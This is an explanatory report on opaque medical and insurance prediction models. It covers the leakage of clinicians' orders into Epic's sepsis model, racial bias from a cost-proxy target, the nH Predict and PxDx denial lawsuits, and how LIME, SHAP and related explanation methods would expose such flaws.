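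The Michigan team and Epic disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from two federal agencies, while Epic relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors called the codes imprecise but said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The codes are a proxy target, because a hospital bills for sepsis after somebody has recognised and treated it. A model can predict them well and still be of little use to a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis.

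University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, which is where a good warning would be most useful.

### How a doctor's order gives away the answer

Clinicians who suspect sepsis rarely wait for the patient to meet the formal criteria. They test the blood for bacteria and for lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and start antibiotics. Each order goes into the electronic record that supplies the model's data, and the model's first version included antibiotics among its inputs.

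Suppose a patient has a score of 3 in a hospital where a score of 6 triggers an alert. At 2 p.m. a doctor notices that the patient is confused and feverish, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 2.20 the order enters the model's data and the score jumps to 8. At 2.55 the last laboratory result arrives and the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation would count this as a correct warning 35 minutes in advance, although the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. The scores are invented, but 55 minutes was the actual median time between the order for antibiotics and patients meeting the criteria.

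That figure comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such late predictions. The researchers studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

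| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model could look good or useless depending on how late in a patient's care the evaluation counted its predictions. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. It was 0.61 when they counted those made before an order for fluids. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as perhaps "cribbing" their suspicions.

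Leaked suspicion accounts for only part of the fall. There is also less information of every kind early in a hospital stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when clinicians first acted and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, past visits, and age and similar facts, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 0.09 of the fall in Epic's AUC may therefore come from having less information, and the other 0.06 from losing the clues in doctors' orders. This division is rough because the two models also differed in other ways.

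The scoring method may also have lowered the figures. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours. Patients who never had sepsis, and for whom nobody ordered these tests or treatments, therefore had far more time to reach a high score by chance, which could explain an AUC below 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, criticises studies that rely on one score per patient. It reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

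Outside tests, rather than any explanation method, exposed the fault, and the decisive test required only the scores and the times of the orders. People already knew that antibiotics were an input, however, and this had raised suspicions. In a 2021 headline cited by Kamran and colleagues, the news site STAT suggested that the model's variables might explain its failures. If Epic had published the weights, a doctor could have objected to a positive score for antibiotics, just as a doctor could object to a negative score for asthma. But the weight alone would not have shown how much of the AUC depended on antibiotics, because that also depends on when doctors place their orders.

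### Epic's reply and its second version

An Epic spokesperson responded that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its positive effect on patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The response is partly fair, because Michigan's study measured predictions, not outcomes. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis might still help if it brings a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside sooner. The evidence is mixed, however, as Kamran and colleagues mention another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

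By then Epic had already replaced the model. Version 2, released in 2022, consists of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. It is trained to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which is based on signs of infection and failing organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, from April 2026, lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs, so its predictions can still reflect some of what doctors do.

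Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on about 227,000 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they repeated Michigan's test, counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. The first version's worst fault seems to be largely gone, even though the model still has access to treatment orders.

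Most of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case due to begin in the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores at that stage. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of all sepsis cases.

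Even early predictions of sepsis may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted sepsis four hours before that point would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average.

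A deeper problem is that the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whom doctors miss therefore count as healthy, as with the model of sepsis in children, and if the model flags one of them, the study records a false alarm. An alert can also appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals switched to version 2, which suggests that this effect was not large, but all four hospitals had used the first version's alerts before. To find out whether the model detects sepsis that doctors overlook, physicians would have to review the records of people who were never treated for it.

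Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the older version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

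## What goes wrong when health insurers use models that outsiders cannot inspect?

Epic's first sepsis model learned from billing codes, but financial data has caused more serious errors in other models. Insurers and hospitals use models to choose who gets extra help, project how long someone will need care and sort claims, and patients rarely learn that a model was involved. Researchers found a serious bias in one such model because they could compare its scores with patients' medical records. Much less is known about nH Predict, a tool at the centre of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, because no outsider has published such a comparison.

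### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a nurse who checks on them between appointments. Places are limited, so they use a commercial model to score their patients and offer places to those with the highest scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such model, which affected millions of people. They used the records of a large academic hospital, where patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically.

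The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the model did not use race as an input. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

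The problem arose because the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's cost as a proxy for how sick they were. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The cost predictions were about equally good for both groups, so testing them against held-out bills would not have revealed the problem.

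A model can predict costs exactly and still rank patients badly. Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat, but patients who live far from a clinic miss appointments and so cost $3,000 less a year. A patient with four conditions who lives nearby costs $12,000, and so does a patient with five who lives far away. A model that predicts both bills to the dollar gives them the same score. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more, the distant patient needs one more condition than the nearby one to qualify.

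Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated how much the bias changed who got help. They simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, though this increase was simulated rather than observed at a hospital that had changed its programme.

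*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings came from one model at one academic centre and may not apply elsewhere. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias, which partly answers this concern. Black patients collectively had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study does not report how many health systems went on to use a corrected version. Newspapers identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum.

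### Could an explanation have revealed the bias?

To find the bias, the researchers needed the scores, bills and medical records for the same patients, and few outsiders can get all three. They did not use any explanation of the model.

Reading the cost model might not have helped much. A doctor who read the pneumonia model could object to the graph for asthma, but the cost model had no graph for race. Each of its inputs probably looked reasonable, because more diagnoses and more past spending do predict higher bills. A post-hoc explanation that listed the most important inputs would have been faithful and still looked harmless. The important information was the model's target, which was cost. Anyone who knew this, and knew that some groups get less care than they need, could have predicted the bias, though not its size, without seeing any scores.

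Adding data can make a model that predicts a proxy more harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case and recommends, as a general rule, leaving out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it raises the prediction of the proxy but lowers that of the real outcome, or the reverse. Suppose patients who live far from a clinic are somewhat sicker than their records suggest, because some of their illnesses are undiagnosed, but also cost less. A cost model that includes distance will lower their scores when it should raise them. Dropping distance would make the model worse at predicting costs but better at finding sick people, so a developer who checked only the cost predictions would keep distance in the model.

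Counting chronic conditions measures need better than adding up bills, but it still misses undiagnosed illness, as the sepsis labels did. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

### What nH Predict does

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide the cover. An insurer therefore keeps more money when it pays for less care. After leaving hospital, an older patient may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how much of this to cover.

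nH Predict projects how long a patient will need such care. Wendell Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and produces a number of days. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, which paid roughly $2.5 billion for it.

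UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019. It has also given the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with more serious needs. According to an internal naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a care coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to work out where the patient should go next.

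The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was in hospital in May 2022, that somebody appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies nearly everything else of substance.

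The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, not a doctor, determined when coverage ended. Potter describes this as fact in Lokken's case, but no court has decided it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, Optum says that nH Predict supports care and does not adjudicate claims, and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana calls the allegations false and denies using nH Predict to make adverse coverage decisions.

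Even if a doctor signed every denial, the projection could still determine most of them. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each stay, a projection of 19 days left less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could allow one person an extra week only if others left earlier. Either way, the staff who dealt with patients would have had a strong reason to treat the projection as a limit.

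A projection can be accurate on average and still make a bad limit. Imagine five similar patients who need 10, 12, 17, 20 and 36 days of care. The average is 19, so a model that projects 19 days for each has no error on average. An insurer that stopped paying after 19 days would cut off two of the five too early, one of them by 17 days. The other three would go home before the limit, but their unused days would not help the two who needed more care.

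Length of stay may also be a proxy target, because how long past patients stayed depended partly on how long their insurers paid. If some left when their money ran out, a model trained on their stays would project too few days for people who need more. If an insurer then enforced those projections and trained the next version on the resulting stays, the model would look more accurate with each version, a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one in the radiotherapy example. Nobody has shown that this happened with nH Predict. Checking would require knowing which stays went into the database and whether the company has retrained the model.

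### What the Senate found about denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concerns prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. During these years, the company was automating parts of the process, and naviHealth had begun managing post-hospital care for its members. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the technology caused the rise, but the rates alone can't show that it did or that the extra denials were wrong.

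Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company emphasised that this care was a "high-cost intervention". The investigators found no evidence of how far Humana used predictive technology to deny requests, so an insurer may be able to raise its denial rate a great deal just by instructing its staff. The subcommittee's staff called the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion.

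The Senate figures also don't measure exactly what happened to Lokken. They cover requests for permission to enter a nursing facility, but Lokken was already in one when the insurer stopped paying. nH Predict could affect decisions to end payment without changing decisions about admission.

There is more direct evidence about a different model from nH Predict, an "auto authorization model" that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021. According to minutes of a committee meeting, cases were handled faster and more were denied, and the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, since a program can find a line in a long record that a nurse overlooks. But reviewers may also have started to agree with whatever the program highlighted. Doctors could have tested this by reviewing the extra denials again without knowing what the model had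 suggested. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

CVS gives a clearer example of a questionable target. It tested a model meant to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be denied. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals, and they were ten times as common for care after hospital as for acute hospital admissions. By this measure, a model that always agreed with CVS would have made no mistakes, whatever happened to the patients. CVS's overall denial rate for care after hospital stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests for which it required prior authorisation rose by 57.5%, while membership rose by about 40%.

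### Why 90% is not the error rate

In the best-known claim about nH Predict, plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knew the tool had "a 90% error rate", a phrase InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* quotes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that the figure comes from appeals. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

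Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeeded. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeals would not establish how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so the total number of wrong denials could be anything from 18 to 9,998. The table gives three invented possibilities that all produce the same appeal figures.

| Wrong denials out of 10,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
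|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 18 (3.6%) | 2 (0.02%) | 90% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 18 (0.9%) | 2 (0.03%) | 90% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 18 (0.2%) | 2 (0.2%) | 90% |

The true rate would be 90% only if patients with weak cases were as likely to appeal as patients with strong ones. People probably appeal more often when their doctor tells them the denial is absurd, in which case 90% is too high. But some of the patients with the best cases may be too ill or confused to appeal, which would tend to make 90% too low.

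A successful appeal is also weak evidence that the model made an error. The patient's doctor may have sent in records that were missing the first time, the patient may have got worse, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth fighting. nH Predict projects how many days of care a patient will need, so its error would be the difference between the number it projects and the number the patient needed.

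If almost every challenged denial is overturned, the insurer has good reason to examine the unchallenged ones. Independent doctors could review a random sample of these without seeing the model. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

Industry-wide figures give a firmer minimum. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers or reviewers therefore reversed about one denial in ten. Patients did not appeal the other 88% or so, and nobody knows how many of those denials would have survived an appeal.

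Insurers could also make their appeal figures less informative. The Senate investigators found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer might use such predictions to correct bad denials, but it could also approve only the requests of people likely to appeal and keep denying everyone else. Its record on appeals would then improve even if most of its denials were still wrong. The report's summary does not say whether UnitedHealthcare ever used such a model.

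### Why the lawsuit may not reveal how the model works

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in contracts. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so the two remaining legal claims depend on whether the company kept that promise.

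Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the dispute is about whether the insurer did what its contract promised. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate, and even perfect accuracy would not be a complete defence.

This had an important consequence when the plaintiffs asked for documents. In U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of material:

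- documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- records of the company's internal AI Review Board that concern the tool
- performance reviews and pay records for the staff who recommend care after hospital
- documents about buying naviHealth to handle this kind of care, and about any savings the company expected.

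But the judge refused to make the company produce the model's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they mattered to a breach-of-contract claim. The plaintiffs may learn what the company wanted nH Predict to do and how it rewarded staff for following it, but not necessarily why the model projected a particular number of days for Lokken. The public may learn even less, because ArentFox Schiff expects the documents not to be made public.

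The judge's choice makes sense for the contract claim, because a log of dates could be better evidence than source code. If coverage usually ended on the projected date even when the patient's own doctor had recommended more time, it would be hard to argue that the projection was only advice. The company's account would be more convincing if reviewers often departed from the projection after reading a patient's notes. Kamran and colleagues tested the sepsis model in a similar way, using its scores and the times of doctors' orders. But finding a faulty target or a shortcut inside nH Predict would probably require some of the material that the judge withheld.

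The case was still at an early stage in September 2026. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want to calculate their losses from what members overpaid for their plans. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised. If a court accepted the defence, it could block that argument without deciding anything about the tool.

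The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law's docket for the case lists another scheduling order on 18 September, but no ruling by that date on whether the case can go ahead as a class action or on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Under the schedule set in May, the case would not be ready for trial until December 2027. Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines* reported in summer 2026 that two senators had demanded new records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers about AI and denials of care after a hospital stay.

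### Cigna's doctors and the one-second review

Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which it covers that procedure. This is closer to a table lookup than a prediction, and a patient could understand the rule if Cigna showed the relevant line of the table. The lawsuit is about what happened after the lookup. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna automatically rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second.

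Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a tool like this even handled their claim. The judge accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not denied the claims of three of the plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, and ruled that these three could not sue over the tool. This was settled only after they had filed a lawsuit.

In August 2026, both sides agreed to remove one plaintiff and his individual claims from the case (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). The claims of the two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and of the class they hope to represent were not affected, so the case continued. Because the agreement does not state otherwise, the federal rules would normally let Abbas sue again. The agreement mentions no payment and no admission by Cigna.

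Twelve days later, the parties proposed a new timetable in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to certify the class. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

### Must insurers show the model's logic?

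Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including their medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Guidance issued in February 2024 by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, allows an insurer to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end coverage based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition. The Lokken plaintiffs say UnitedHealth failed to do almost exactly this, although Lokken's own coverage ended before the rule existed.

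Under the same rule, insurers must publish any coverage criteria of their own, and CMS says that an algorithm may not apply unpublished ones. Patients whose care is ending are also entitled to specific reasons. These requirements reveal some of the reasoning behind a decision. However, an insurer can meet them by stating that a patient can now walk 50 metres unaided, without mentioning that three weeks earlier a model had projected the discharge date.

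California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars algorithms from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. Any algorithm an insurer uses must consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group. Insurers must also periodically review how well the tool performs. They must let state regulators inspect it, but the act does not give patients or their lawyers the same access.

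Other states have since passed laws of their own, with different priorities.

| Rule | Who must make a denial | Who can examine the model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule (2024) | A qualified health professional, after considering the individual patient | No specific right to inspect it, though coverage criteria must be public |
| California (2025) | A licensed physician or other qualified professional | State regulators |
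| Texas (2025) | A person, since an automated system may not make a denial even in part | The state insurance commissioner, who may audit how insurers use it |
| Arizona (July 2026) | A medical director who uses independent judgement | No specific right to inspect it |

All four therefore require a human decision, and two also let a regulator inspect the tool or its use. None gives patients anything like the European right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision. The state laws also have limited force in Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides much state regulation, as it did with several of the Lokken plaintiffs' claims.

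Federal policy has not moved steadily towards more disclosure. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Only licensed clinicians can deny a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that the reviews save.

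A reviewer's signature is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has only a second to consider each case or has a target to meet. According to the plaintiffs in the PxDx case, Cigna's doctors did sign the denials. The Senate investigators warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" what an algorithm recommends, even when an insurer uses it only to approve requests. They recommended that CMS extend its rules for the committees that oversee insurers' reviews, collect denial figures for each type of care and audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. Auditors could then find a harmful system without understanding its model.

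Access to a model helps regulators only if they check the right things. A regulator who inspected the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have found that it predicted cost accurately and did not use race as a variable. An insurer could have passed a periodic performance review with those cost predictions. To find the fault, the regulator would also have had to ask what the model was trained to predict and compare its scores with how ill the patients were.

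## Can an explanation added to an opaque model be trusted to show the flaw?

The Pittsburgh researchers presumed that their neural network had learned to treat asthma as protective, but they could not check. Computer scientists have since developed post-hoc explanation methods, many of which need only a model's predictions, so anyone who can submit cases to an opaque model can try to explain it. These methods would probably have exposed the asthma rule. They are less reliable when nobody suspects the fault, especially in models that analyze images.

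### What four methods would show about asthma

The invented model below predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of death from two facts.

| | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 4% |
| Older | 15% | 11% |

Anyone can see the fault in this table. Explanation methods are meant for models with far too many features to write out in a table, but a small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

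A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To plot asthma, a program sets it to "yes" in every patient's record, leaves everything else alone and averages the predictions. It then does the same with "no". For any value v of the feature, the average is

PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, rest of patient 1) + … + f(v, rest of patient n)]

where f is the model and n is the number of patients. If half the patients are older, the average is (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5% with asthma and (5 + 15)/2 = 10% without it. A doctor could object to this drop of 2.5 points just as easily as to the asthma graph in a readable model.

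An average can also hide a fault. If a model lowered its predicted risk for older asthmatics by 4 points and raised it for younger ones by 4, the plot would be flat. The average can also include predictions for patients who could not exist. To plot the effect of age, the method would set everyone's age to 86, including that of pregnant women, and average the model's predictions.

LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

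1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, with some features removed or changed in each.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the real patient.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted predictions, usually a sum of a few features.

The fitting step finds the formula g that minimizes the total of weight × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies z. For the older patient with asthma, the possible copies are the four cells of the table. Suppose the real record has a weight of 1 and each change to it halves the weight. The best formula then starts at 6.3, subtracts 3 for asthma and adds 8 for old age, which gives this patient a risk of 11.3% instead of the model's 11%.

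These numbers depend on the weights. If all four copies counted equally, asthma would get −2.5 and age +8.5. If the copy with both changes did not count, they would get −4 and +7. With dozens of features, a program can try only a random sample of copies, so two runs may give different explanations of the same prediction. *TRACE* (2026) argues that a lender could not defend such an explanation to a regulator. A developer can fix the random seed so that the explanation is always the same, but *LIMEtree* (2020) calls this an illusion of stability.

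SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline prediction among the patient's features. It uses Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. If the baseline is a younger patient without asthma, with a risk of 5%, and the older patient with asthma has a risk of 11%, SHAP divides the 6-point difference between age and asthma. It adds the two features one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the change in risk from adding each one.

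| Order | Contribution of asthma | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma first, then age | 4 − 5 = −1 | 11 − 4 = +7 |
| Age first, then asthma | 11 − 15 = −4 | 15 − 5 = +10 |
| Average | −2.5 | +8.5 |

The two averages add up to the 6 points. For a model with p features, the contribution of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the prediction with those features taken from the patient and the rest from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Seven features have only 128 combinations, but the 46 in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion, so SHAP programs have to use random samples or methods designed for a particular kind of model.

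This explanation would have revealed the asthma rule. The −2.5 means the model rates the patient as safer because of asthma, and a doctor would know this is wrong, or at least that it needs explaining. But the doctor would have to be looking at a patient with asthma, because with this baseline the explanation for any other patient would give asthma a contribution of zero. Plotting the contributions for many patients together avoids this problem.

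The choice of baseline also changes the explanation. If the baseline is an older patient without asthma, the same patient's asthma contributes −4 and age contributes nothing.

An explanation that lists only a few features may also miss the flaw, because a contribution of −2.5 may rank too low to be included. *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes* (Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues, 2019) applied LIME to a model trained on the second Pittsburgh dataset and showed doctors the six strongest features for each patient. Asthma could not have appeared on any list, because it was not one of the model's 41 features.

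A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the decision. If the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 12%, the older patient with asthma goes home, but would have stayed without the asthma. Reporting this would clearly warn of the flaw. But in a real model, the same decision usually has many counterfactuals. A program might report that the patient would have stayed if their blood pressure had been slightly lower, which sounds sensible and does not reveal the asthma rule. DiCE, one of the methods that *ExplainBench* (2025) covers, looks for a diverse set of counterfactuals, which makes it more likely that one will reveal the rule. However, *TRACE* considers counterfactuals a poor basis for a regulator's audit, because they are designed not to reveal the model's underlying logic.

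### Is an explanation that is right 90% of the time any use?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin concludes that if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

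The 10% of decisions on which the imitation and the neural network disagree may also be the ones that matter. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have asthma. A simple imitation could ignore asthma and still agree with the network at least 90% of the time by matching its decisions about the other 900 patients. It would then omit the network's rule about asthma, which is the one rule that puts people in danger.

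An incomplete explanation can still reveal a gross error. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary websites about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these clues did worse on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69%.

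LIME's formulas were rough imitations of that model, but they were good enough to reveal a serious fault. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against using an explanation to conclude that a model is sound than against using one to find faults. If an explanation suggests that asthma lowers the predicted risk, the hospital can check by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and running the model again. A reassuring explanation is harder to check because the fault may be in something it left out.

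Anyone who relies on an unchecked explanation may accuse a model wrongly. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS, the secret score used in American courts, with a linear model that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica should not have concluded this from its own model. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

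Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model an explanation captures. They added up the effects each method reported for the features and compared the totals with the model's predictions on held-out cases. Their score, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation no better than always giving the model's average prediction. They tested four kinds of opaque model on 13 real datasets, including ones on breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease.

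SHAP averaged a score of 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME scored low partly because it underestimated effects, and rescaling them raised its score to 0.76. The ranking also depended on the data. On synthetic data with unrelated features, partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP, as the researchers had proved it should.

A high score does not guarantee that an explanation shows the fault. Suppose that half the patients in the asthma example are older and that one in ten in each age group has asthma. An explanation that adds up the partial dependence effects of age and asthma has an R² of 0.99. One that includes only age has an R² of 0.97, almost as high, even though it leaves out the asthma rule.

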